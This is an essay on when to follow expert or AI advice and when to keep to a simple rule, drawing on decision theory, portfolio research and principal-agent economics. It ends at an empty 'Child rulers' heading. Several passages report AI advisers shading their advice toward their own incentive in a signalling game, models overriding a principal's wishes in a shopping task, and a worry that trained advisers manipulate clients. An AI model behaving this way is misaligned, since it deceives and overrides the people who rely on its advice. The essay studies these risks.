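# When to follow expert AI advice and when to keep to a simple rule

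## The choice between advice and a fixed rule

People facing a decision can often get advice from someone who knows more, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial planner, and anyone with a phone can now get it from an AI system. They usually ask the expert and follow the recommendation. They could instead choose a simple rule beforehand and keep to it whatever the experts recommend, and in some fields the people who do this get better results. Economists, psychologists and decision theorists have studied when that happens. The question has become more pressing as AI advisers come to know more than the people they advise.

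A saver who puts money aside every month for retirement can buy an index fund, which holds all the securities in a published list in fixed proportions. She can also ask an adviser, human or AI, to recommend particular shares, or buy an active fund, whose managers choose securities to try to beat an index. These experts know far more about companies than she does. Yet most active funds have trailed their index over long periods after fees, so index investing has become the standard example of a rule that beats expertise.

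The saver is the *principal*, the person or body (such as a hospital or ministry) that makes the decision and bears its results. The *adviser* is a person or AI system that knows more about the matter than the principal and recommends an action. The saver's *default policy* is to buy the index fund every month. A default policy is a simple rule, set in advance, that the principal can follow without advice.

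*Deference* means doing what the adviser recommends because the adviser recommends it. Someone who follows a rule may take the same action without deferring. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that following the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 would move savers towards broader holdings of diversified share funds. A saver who already owned such a fund before a chatbot recommended it has not deferred to the chatbot. The choice between advice and a rule matters only when they would lead to different actions.

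### Four uses of advice

She can follow the advice, and buy what the adviser picks. She can ignore it, and buy the index fund.

She can also give the advice partial weight. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, writes this as a formula for organisations that use AI recommendations: the action taken equals α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times that of a "reference" process the organisation has validated separately. At α = 0 the organisation keeps to the reference, and at α = 1 it follows the AI entirely. A saver with α = 0.1 puts a tenth of her money into the adviser's picks and the rest into the index fund.

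Lastly, she can keep the rule but list exceptions in advance. For example, she buys the index fund every month unless she has lost her job or the fund has raised its fee above a level she wrote down at the start. The adviser then only has to tell her whether one of the listed conditions holds. Psychologists who compare experts with formulas have long disagreed about how many exceptions a rule can have before it effectively stops being a rule.

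### Second-order strategies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1998) analyze this kind of choice in general terms in *Second-Order Decisions*. They define a second-order decision as the choice of a strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier. People make this choice before the ordinary decision comes up. The paper lists eight overlapping strategies, and the saver could use any of them.

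| Strategy | What the person does | The saver's version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Settles nearly all cases in advance | Buys the index fund every month |
| Presumption | Acts on an assumption until someone rebuts it | Buys the index fund unless shown a strong reason not to |
| Standard | Adopts a vague test and applies it on the spot | Avoids "excessive" risk |
| Routine | Forms a deliberate habit | Pays in on the day her wages arrive |
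| Small steps | Makes a narrow, reversible choice first | Tries the adviser with a small sum for a year |
| Picking | Chooses at random | Tosses a coin between two near-identical index funds |
| Heuristic | Uses a mental shortcut | Buys the fund with the lowest fee |
| Delegation | Hands the decision to someone else | Lets the adviser choose |

In this scheme, ignoring advice counts as keeping to a rule, and following it counts as delegation. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) also classes acting on an AI recommendation as delegation. Delegation ranges from mere consultation to giving up control entirely, so giving advice partial weight is also delegation, somewhere in the middle of that range.

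Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit distinguish a rule with exceptions from a presumption. The two look much alike, but the difference matters in practice for the saver. Suppose her rule is to buy the index fund except when shares are overpriced, and she cannot tell whether they are. Under a rule with exceptions, she can justify neither buying nor holding back, so she needs the adviser again every month. Under a presumption, she keeps buying until somebody shows her that shares are overpriced. She can therefore follow a rule with an exception without depending on the adviser only if she can recognise for herself when the exception applies.

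In a 2023 version of *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein proposes choosing among the eight by keeping down the combined burden of reaching decisions and harm from errors in them, though he warns that no single scale measures both. A rule takes thought at the start and very little afterwards. It suits people who face many similar decisions, need to plan, or have no delegate they can trust. Delegation moves most of the burden of deciding to someone else. It suits people who cannot devise a workable rule but have a trustworthy delegate. Sunstein observes that technical subjects are a difficult case because they give strong reasons for delegating, but the delegate's judgements may be hard to oversee.

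### Break-even trust

How trustworthy does the adviser have to be? Call a piece of advice sound if following it leaves the principal better off than the default policy would have, before counting the cost of taking advice. Let p be the probability that the advice is sound, G the gain over the default if it is, L the loss against the default if it is not, and c the cost of taking advice, which the principal pays either way. Following the advice then yields, on average,

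pG − (1 − p)L − c

more than the default. This is positive when p(G + L) is greater than L + c, that is, when

p > (L + c) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is *break-even trust*, the probability that advice is sound above which following it beats the default policy.

Suppose the saver's adviser has an unusual idea. If it is sound, she ends up 2 per cent richer than with the index fund, and if it is unsound, 10 per cent poorer. The fee and her time come to 0.2 per cent. So G = 2, L = 10 and c = 0.2, and break-even trust is 10.2/12, or 0.85. She would lose 0.6 per cent on average by following an adviser whose ideas of this kind are sound four times out of five, even though that record seems good.

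When the stakes are equal, an adviser only slightly better than a coin toss can be worth following. If G and L are both 10 and the cost is still 0.2, break-even trust is 10.2/20, or 0.51. If both are 2, it rises to 0.55, because the same cost is larger relative to the stakes. When c is greater than G, break-even trust exceeds 1, and no adviser is good enough.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer arrived at the same formula for medicine in the 1970s, though it never came into wide use in clinical practice. They asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its harms. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. When c is zero, the formula for break-even trust is identical, with G in place of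 B and L in place of H.

In medicine, nobody can put firm numbers on the benefits and harms. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, instead start from the probability and work out how the benefits and harms would have to compare for treatment to make sense. They describe a patient with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and about a 6 per cent chance of developing them. Treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a patient who needs it is about 16 times as harmful as treating one who does not. They judge that it is not, so they would wait. The saver can use the same method. If she thinks the adviser's idea has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and the advice is free, the possible gain has to be at least two-thirds of the possible loss for the idea to be worth following.

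The cost c includes fees and any penalty for using the advice, such as a lower rating from an employer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who has made a first guess at a classification and can switch to an AI's answer. In the model, if only accuracy mattered, she should switch whenever her confidence in her own guess is below the AI's accuracy. If her employer marks her down for relying on AI, she rationally keeps some guesses that she knows are less likely to be right than the AI's answer.

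Estimating p takes care, because an adviser may be excellent on some questions and poor on others, and the principal may be unable to tell which kind she is facing. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls such a person a "blind" user, who adopts an AI model only if its average payoff across all her tasks is at least zero. If she could tell the kinds of question apart, she would do better by following the advice on some and keeping her rule on the rest.

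The formula also shows that partial weight is never the best choice if gain and loss both shrink in proportion to the weight, because half weight brings half the average gain or loss for the same fee. Partial weight can be best if losses grow faster than the weight. For example, if the gain is 2 times the weight and the loss is 10 times the *square* of the weight, with p = 0.8 and c = 0.2, full weight still loses 0.6 on average, ignoring the adviser yields nothing, and a weight of 0.4 gains 0.12. Dixon's simulations compare ways of setting the weight. When the AI's quality stayed poor throughout, a method that pulls the decision straight back towards the reference did best. When quality was high, improving or fragile, a method that kept revising the weight as evidence came in did better.

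Benk and Sokol object to this style of reasoning. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, whose AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. But that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. They argue that calculations about trust work when the goals and possible outcomes are known, and that in many real decisions they are not. Defining soundness by how the principal fares, rather than by whether the adviser's statement is true, addresses the hiker example but makes p much harder to estimate. The saver may not learn for thirty years whether the advice was sound, and by then she may want something else from her money. For decisions like hers, it is better to use the formula as Nixon and colleagues do, to find out what she would have to believe.

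### Error and conflicting interest

Advice can be unsound because the adviser is mistaken or because the adviser's aims differ from the principal's, and the two can look the same from outside. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examines a large sample of Canadian advisers whose clients held expensive, actively managed funds and traded too often. Mostly, these advisers believed what they told people. They typically invested their own money in the same way, and their own net returns, at about −3 per cent a year, were similar to their clients'. Conflicts of interest did occur, and an earlier version of the paper, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reports trades that served only the adviser. But a ban on commissions would not have corrected the advisers' mistaken beliefs.

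Errors caused by a conflict of interest differ in that they go in the same direction every time. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight language models in a game that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel devised in 1982. The model is given a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who tries to guess the number. The model scores best if the guess is too high by a fixed amount, b. In theory, a sender with this incentive should name only a range. The models mostly stated the true number plus b, and it made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own payoff. A receiver who knows b can subtract it to recover the true number, but one who doesn't will be wrong by b every time, even after averaging a hundred messages. The experimenters told the models what their bias was, whereas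 commercial advisers and their clients are seldom told the adviser's bias explicitly.

A long record of good advice is strong evidence against error. Suppose a skilled adviser gives sound advice 95 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 60 per cent. Twenty sound recommendations in a row are nearly ten thousand times as likely to come from the skilled one. But if one skilled adviser is honest and another is waiting to cheat the saver once she entrusts him with her whole pension, both will give the same twenty sound recommendations, so the record gives her no reason to think one more likely than the other. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, showed that an adviser of uncertain motives becomes credible by being reliably useful. Even a hostile adviser therefore has reason to be useful for a while, though at some point he may gain more by exploiting his reputation.

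An adviser's record will reveal a conflict of interest if the adviser benefits itself slightly at the principal's expense with every recommendation, provided the principal sees the results and compares them with what the default would have earned. This condition matters with AI advisers because, in the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to an AI's record only when someone told them the right answers. An adviser's interests can also change after it has built its record. According to the survey of official documents in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), by May 2026 ChatGPT could show advertisements below its responses to some users of its Free and Go plans. The advice it gave before it had advertisers is poor evidence of how it will treat their products.

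People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what a principal should do with an AI adviser more capable than herself. Some think she should keep to her default policy even when the adviser clearly knows more. Others think she should defer to the more capable adviser, as she would to a good doctor. A third group thinks she should defer only when someone spends resources to check whether a piece of advice, or the adviser in general, is sound.

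## The case for keeping to a simple rule

People who favour a fixed rule usually accept that the adviser knows more than they do, but they doubt that someone who knows less can tell when to follow the advice. For example, a saver who will drop her rule for a good enough argument will sometimes drop it for a bad one, because the two feel the same to her.

### What being convinced is worth

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* rewrites ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for it, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for doubting it, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe historians.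 Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. Since he did not want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, he now believes the archaeology professors. If someone gives him a brilliant argument that they are wrong about the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

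Alexander calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness, and adds that it is the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way. Bayes' theorem makes the point exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convincing if true) / P(convincing if false).

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A saver who gives an investment idea a 10 per cent chance of being sound starts with odds of 1 to 9. Suppose an adviser's case convinces her 90 per cent of the time when the idea is sound and 10 per cent of the time when it is unsound. If she is convinced, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of those two rates, which is 9. Her odds rise to 1 to 1, a 50 per cent chance. Now suppose the adviser argues so well that sound ideas convince her 99 per cent of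 the time and unsound ones 90 per cent. The ratio is then 1.1, so she should raise her estimate only to about 11 per cent, even though she feels as convinced as in the first case.

Break-even trust for the unusual idea in the previous section was 0.85. To get there from 10 per cent, sound ideas must convince her 51 times as often as unsound ones. Even if every sound idea convinced her, unsound ones could do so only about once in fifty times. Few people could claim to judge that well in a subject they don't know, when facing a skilled adviser. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that the more persuasive an AI system becomes, the more easily people mistake fluency for reliability.

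The argument has a gap, though, because the ratio covers only what the saver's own feeling of conviction adds. The adviser's recommendation is itself separate evidence, and it could be strong if the adviser seldom recommends bad ideas. Alexander's reasoning justifies disregarding how good the pitch was, but not the adviser's record. To keep the rule against an adviser with an excellent record, she needs a further reason, such as the worry that the adviser is behaving well only until there is enough money to be worth taking.

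Alexander's readers raised other objections. One said that people can learn to judge strange claims. Though not a biologist, she said she could tell whether a medical study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and whether a theory needs five things to be true or only one. Another replied that some people with science doctorates sound just as self-aware and think global warming is a hoax. A third suggested testing claims against reality. Alexander replied that people can usually choose which of several conflicting studies to believe. He agreed that cranks do worst on questions that anyone can easily test, but it is not easy to test whether a pension plan was wise.

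A fourth reader had followed the dispute between creationists and biologists and found that it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander thought this case was unusual, because biologists have written point-by-point rebuttals of creationist arguments and historians rarely do this for pseudohistory. AI systems have since made rebuttals easy to produce. But a system that can write a convincing rebuttal of anything can also write one of a true claim, so the saver may just go through Alexander's loop faster. She can at least use the system to estimate her own ratio, by asking for the best case for the opposite trade and seeing whether it convinces her as well.

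Perhaps people are harder to fool than Alexander supposes. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes a long dispute over whether people are basically credulous or careful. Researchers who think people are careful argue that people mostly go wrong when a belief has little practical effect on their lives. If so, a saver is less likely to be fooled about her pension than Alexander was about the Bronze Age. The Canadian financial advisers in the previous section count against this, since they put their own savings into the same expensive funds they recommended.

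In the version of the argument he reposted in 2019, Alexander says he trusts his own reason in most matters, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also concedes that only people without this helplessness can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. A society in which everyone kept to the rule would therefore miss such errors, though this would do little harm to any one saver.

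### Who wrote the rule

Experts usually designed the rule. Alexander ends up believing professors, and he praises doctors who ignore exciting new studies until review bodies have assessed them. The saver did not invent the index fund, so she may just be deferring to a different set of experts.

An investor who keeps to a simple rule, such as buying index funds, is still largely deferring to experts, but she avoids deferring to one expert, in private, about the decision in front of her. Many people have had years to attack the case for index funds, including fund managers who would have profited from refuting it. A new argument that an adviser composes for her alone has faced no such opposition. The people who made the case for index funds had also never heard of her, so they could not have shaped it to get her money.

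This answer is only as good as the consensus behind the rule. Alexander found *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book attacking mainstream nutrition science, "terrifying" because it made a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong, and he had no good way to tell whether its author was another Velikovsky. Someone in his position keeps the rule because they have nothing better, but that doesn't show the rule is right.

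### Fitting noise

Even an honest adviser with no skill at persuasion can do worse than a simple rule if it overfits, meaning that it learns too much from too little data. A method with many adjustable parameters will fit the random variation in past data as well as the real patterns, and its forecasts will then reproduce that random variation.

The best-known demonstration concerns how to divide money among assets. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz derived the best division for an investor who cares only about the average and variance of her return. His method requires an expected return and a variance for every asset, and a correlation for every pair. The investor has to estimate all of these, usually from past returns, which means 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The crudest alternative is to split the money equally among the N assets, which requires no estimates. Economists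 call this the 1/N rule.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 optimising models, several of them designed specifically to cope with estimation error, against an equal split (1/N) on seven datasets. None of the models was consistently better than the equal split on return for the risk taken, the riskless return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading.

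The 2006 draft of the paper, *1/N*, explains the procedure. Each month the authors estimated the inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months, formed the portfolio, and recorded what it earned in the following month. They then calculated its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. For comparison, they worked out what Markowitz's method would have achieved with hindsight, using averages and correlations from the whole period. These are the monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets:

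| Dataset | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, plus four market factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The theory is sound, and an investor who knew the right inputs would do far better than 1/N, but an investor using the inputs actually available to her does worse.

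The draft shows how a small error in estimating returns can produce extreme portfolio weights. Two assets are identical, each with an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best division is half and half. But an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent instead of 8. Because the standard deviations are equal, Markowitz's weights are proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91 for the second. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 635 per cent of her wealth in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second. She would have to borrow and sell more than five times her wealth in the second asset to buy more of the first. Such a mistake would not be unusual, because with ten years of data on two such assets, their average returns would differ by a percentage point or more about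 a quarter of the time by chance alone.

DeMiguel and colleagues estimate how much data the basic Markowitz method and its extensions would need to outperform an equal split of money across assets. Using figures typical of American shares, they put it at around 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

One argument for the simple rule is that a cleverer adviser has the same few decades of market history as everybody else. This is a good argument against an adviser who extrapolates from past prices, but a weaker one against an adviser who has other information, such as company accounts, or who allows for estimation error. An adviser who allows for estimation error may recommend the simple rule anyway, and then the saver doesn't have to choose between the advice and the rule.

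The authors used 1/N as a benchmark, not as a recommendation. They expected optimising to do better when there is a long run of data, the assets are few, and the true optimum is much better than an equal split. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) adds that 1/N can beat the estimated optimum even when it is far from the true optimum. 1/N also differs from most index funds, which hold more of the larger companies. In the 2006 draft, a portfolio weighted that way had a lower Sharpe ratio than the equal split in every dataset. The study supports ignoring poor estimates, which is only part of the case for the saver's particular rule.

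*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that the equal split, or 1/N, looks good only because the tests took expected returns from short, rolling samples, which often yield implausible figures. For example, no sensible investor expects shares to lose money for the next ten years because they lost money over the last ten. The researchers' own tests, which Turkington described in Benefits Canada, covered 13 datasets and more than 50,000 optimised portfolios. The researchers claimed no forecasting skill. They either minimised risk without using any information about expected returns, or took average returns over long periods such as 50 years. With these inputs, the optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split. In a 2025 restatement, the researchers object that 1/N treats all information about returns, risks and correlations as worthless.

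The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. In the 2006 draft, one of the best performers against 1/N was a portfolio that minimised risk without short selling and also made no use of expected returns. Its Sharpe ratio was higher than that of 1/N in four of the six datasets reported, though mostly by margins that chance could explain. Both teams therefore found that ignoring recent average returns helps. A 50-year average chosen in advance is also close to a simple rule. Kritzman and colleagues make a good case that 1/N is too crude, but they give no reason to trust an adviser whose forecasts change every month. The CFA Institute's *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (2019) summarises an article by David Allen, Colin Lizieri and Stephen Satchell on investors who can forecast. Optimising can be well worth the trouble for them, so the disagreement is about whether the adviser has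 that skill.

In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) study how to average several forecasts of the return on American shares. They find that equal weights give the smallest error variance if, and only if, each forecast's error has the same total covariance with all the errors, including its own. With two forecasts, this means that their errors have equal variance. The authors then blend equal and optimised weights, using the data to set the proportions. For forecasts one month ahead, the blend was close to equal weights, and it performed better than either equal or optimised weights alone. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the optimised weights did best. The gains shrank when the authors extended the data to the end of 2024. This is evidence for giving elaborate methods partial weight, and more weight where a lasting pattern stands out from the noise.

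Bank regulators have had the same argument. The Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) summarises a paper by two of its officials, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, named after a dog that can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. They found that the leverage ratio, which sets a bank's capital against its total assets without adjusting for risk, predicted crises better than complex measures that weight every asset by its modelled risk. They also say, in extracts reproduced by the climate scientist Judith Curry (2012), that simple strategies do better the smaller the sample. The Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012) records that Erkki Liikanen, then governor of Finland's central bank, responded to Haldane's presentation by recalling H. L. Mencken's remark that every complex problem has an answer that is "clear, simple and wrong". Liikanen also asked whether the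 simple rules would replace the complex ones or be added to them. If they were only added, the rules as a whole would still be complex.

### Auditing and commitment

Compliance with a simple rule is easier to check than the quality of advice. Suppose a pension trustee's rule is to buy a named fund on the first of every month. Anyone with the bank statements can see whether she kept to it. If she follows advice instead, an auditor has to work out what the adviser knew at the time and whether the recommendation made sense, which takes about as much expertise as giving the advice. The rule also makes corruption harder to hide, because a trustee who takes bribes can easily find a clever argument for a bad purchase but would have more trouble explaining why she skipped a scheduled one.

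A fixed rule also removes advisers' reason to try to persuade the trustee. Once they learn that she never departs from the rule, they have nothing to gain by trying. She gets less of this protection if she plans to hear the advice and then decide. People may also find it hard to stay undecided after hearing advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded.

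The AI company Anthropic faced a similar choice when deciding how its model Claude should respond to users who try to talk it into things. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's statement of Claude's intended values, Askell and Carlsmith grant that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and are harder to circumvent through manipulation. They think rules make most sense where errors are very costly, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. For most purposes they still prefer judgement, because rules don't cover every situation.

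One of their instructions takes Alexander's argument a step further. If Claude becomes convinced that helping one entity gain outsized power would be good, it should treat that conviction as a strong sign that it has been compromised or manipulated. Being convinced counts against a conclusion, with a likelihood ratio below 1, when manipulators argue for false conclusions of that kind more convincingly than honest people argue for true ones. If the ratio is one half, a prior of 10 per cent drops to about 5 per cent. A saver might reasonably become more suspicious on hearing a flawless case for moving her whole pension by Friday.

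A simple rule is sometimes wrong, and following it consistently doesn't make up for the harm. A saver may have listed losing her job and a rise in the fund's fee as exceptions, but not thought of a terminal illness or a change in tax law. The rule can still be worth keeping if such cases are rarer than those in which she would wrongly abandon it. Suppose the rule is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and costs her 10 each time, or 0.2 on average. If she stayed open to argument, she would catch every one of these cases, but suppose advisers would also talk her out of the rule in 5 per cent of the cases where it was right, again at a cost of 10. That comes to 0.49 on average, so she should keep the rule. If they succeeded in only 1 per cent of those cases, the average cost would be about 0.1, and she should listen. The choice therefore depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad. She can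 also improve the rule without opening it to persuasion, for example by revising it once a year, with no adviser present and no purchase pending.

Other people can exploit a rule they know about. If the saver always buys the fund with the lowest fee, a provider can advertise a low fee and charge her more in other ways. The Bank of England argues for simpler rules partly because complex ones lead people to "manage to the rules", but simple rules can have the same effect. A bank that has to hold the same capital against every asset has a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones that pay more. Haldane wanted to combine a smaller rulebook with experienced supervisors who used more judgement.

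How much a rule's predictability matters depends on who is following the rule. Nobody gains much by predicting one saver's monthly purchase. But if a tax office inspected every return with deductions above 10,000, thousands of people would gain by knowing this, and many would claim just under that amount. The office can keep its rule and also inspect some returns below the threshold at random.

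## The case for deferring to a more capable adviser

A saver who keeps to her rule whatever the adviser recommends makes no use of what the adviser knows. People who favour deference think this is usually a waste. They can point to the theorem in decision theory that someone who reasons perfectly never expects to lose by using free information.

### Free information

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof that acting on more evidence does at least as well, on average, as acting on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle his proof answered. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined a bettor with two estimates of a horse's chances, one based only on the fact that the champion jockey will ride it and the other on everything the bettor knows. Each estimate is correct for the evidence it uses, so the puzzle is why the bettor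 should rely on the second. Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched the result in the 1920s but never published it, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

The saver's unusual idea from the first section gains her 2 per cent if it is sound and loses her 10 per cent if it isn't. Suppose she thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of being sound. If she has to decide at once, the idea is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 per cent on average, so she buys the index fund and gets zero.

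Now somebody offers her a free report. Reports of this kind are favourable for 90 per cent of sound ideas and 10 per cent of unsound ones. The chance that the idea is sound and the report is favourable is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the same method gives the chances of the other three combinations.

| Report | Average contribution of the idea | Index fund | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.63 × 2 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.96 | 0 | The idea |
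| Unfavourable | 0.07 × 2 − 0.27 × 10 = −2.56 | 0 | Index fund |

The idea's two entries add up to −1.6. Without the report, she has to choose one column and take its total, and the better total is zero. With the report, she can take the better entry in each row, for a total of 0.96.

The general proof is the same table with any number of rows and columns. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k times the average payoff of action j when k is the result. Then

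Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The left side is what she expects to get if she looks first, and the right side is what she expects to get if she doesn't. The left can't be smaller, because after looking she could still choose the same column in every row. The two are equal only when one action is best whatever the result, so looking could never change her decision.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists the proof's assumptions. Looking must not use up anything she values, and it must not change what she is looking at. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it. She must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. In Skyrms's counterexample, a prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of what the experiment shows.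 The proof also relies on Savage's version of expected utility, and it fails in evidential decision theory, in which people treat their own choices as evidence about the state of the world.

Scott Alexander's worry about clever arguments is that people like him don't meet the requirement about revising beliefs. Suppose reports are favourable for 99 per cent of sound ideas and 90 per cent of unsound ones, but the saver still believes the old figures. She will buy whenever the report is favourable, and lose 1.3 per cent on average. If she knew the true figures, she would buy the index fund whether or not the report was favourable, and the report would be worth nothing to her. So Good and Alexander don't contradict each other, because only someone who can't discount an adviser's reports correctly has a reason to ignore them.

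### Advice that displaces enquiry

Even correct advice can lead to worse decisions if the person who gets it stops gathering information herself. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows this with a model of a decision maker who reasons perfectly but for whom gathering information takes effort.

In one example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. There is a 30 per cent chance that the patient has a mild form of the illness, where treatment is worth 1, and a 10 per cent chance of a severe form, where it is worth 3. There is also a 60 per cent chance of a condition that makes treatment harmful, where it is worth −3. Not treating is worth zero. The doctor can run tests, but more informative tests take more effort. On her own, she runs some tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average. Subtracting 0.244 for her effort leaves 0.120.

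Then an AI system tells her, with perfect accuracy, whether the patient has the severe form. If so, she treats. If not, the odds are two to one that treatment would do harm, and she no longer thinks further tests are worth the trouble, so she sends the patient home. Her decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. She puts no effort into testing, so her net result rises from 0.120 to 0.300, but the quality of her decisions falls by about 18 per cent. Patients with the mild form are worse off, because her tests would have found some of them.

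This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the doctor is better off once her own effort is counted. Her patients are worse off on average, because they bear the results of the decision and gain nothing from the effort she saves. A saver who manages her own money is in a better position than these patients, because she gets back the evenings she would have spent reading fund reports. Members of a pension scheme are no better placed than the patients if their trustee reads less because an AI adviser has reassured him.

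Chen and colleagues prove that this harm can't occur when there are only two possible states, as in the saver's table above. In another of their examples, a reviewer sorts cases into three important categories and one routine one. Advice draws some of the reviewer's attention towards the routine category, but the loss is only about half of one per cent. Advice that reveals the true state always gives the best decisions. But wherever some advice does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers the quality of decisions and then raises it, so a somewhat better adviser can be worse than none. Making the advice easier to interpret can also lower the quality of decisions.

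If effort is measured using Shannon entropy, as economists most often do, advice never leaves the doctor herself worse off. Under another measure, advice can lower both the quality of her decisions and her net result after accounting for effort. This can happen only if hearing the advice makes her own later enquiry require more effort, because otherwise she could run the same tests she would have run without it.

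An employer who expects this may not want the best AI available. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who wants an employee to keep learning about the choices. That employer is more likely to leave the decision to the employee and to spend less on making the AI reliable.

### Whether smarter agents serve worse

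Good's theorem is about information, but an adviser may also have its own interests. A more capable adviser knows more that could help the saver, but would also be better at cheating her. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that greater capability makes the cheating worse overall.

Economists study this question as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent, such as an adviser, to act for her. Because she can't see everything the agent knows and does, he can keep something extra for himself, called an *agency rent*. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, lists conditions that economists have found make this problem harder, including hidden information and actions, noisy evidence about outcomes, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. He observes that greater intelligence is not on the list. In most of the models,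 agents are perfectly rational, yet their rents are still modest.

Hanson asks the reader to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that smarter agents would leave the child worse off, and suspects the opposite. He expects gains and losses to grow together. If an agent does twice as much for the child, the child may also lose twice as much to the agent's self-dealing and still come out ahead.

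Hanson was answering an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which he quotes at length. Christiano points out that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It can find pitches that get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't find ways to help him work out whether she deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals that can be measured quickly and goals that can't. Investors who want to do some good in the world would end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".

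The same mechanism can affect the saver. A firm can measure within a day whether she liked a conversation with its AI adviser, and within a month whether she moved money into its funds, but it has to wait thirty years to find out whether she retired comfortably. An adviser trained on the quick measurements may become very good at making her feel prudent, whether or not its advice helps her retire comfortably.

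Hanson qualifies his claim with "all else equal", which may well not hold for AI advisers. A more capable adviser probably has more hidden information, and thousands of copies of one model may find it easy to coordinate, both of which are on Hanson's list. But anyone who can run one copy of a model can run another, so AI agents may be easier to replace than human ones, and competition between them would keep rents down.

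There is a little direct evidence on models of different ability. A reader replied to Hanson with a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4 both overrode their principal's wishes in a simple shopping task. GPT-4 adjusted its behaviour less than GPT-3.5 did to what the principal could see. Comparing models of different ability is the right kind of test, but two models that are now long out of date don't establish a trend.

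### Child rulers

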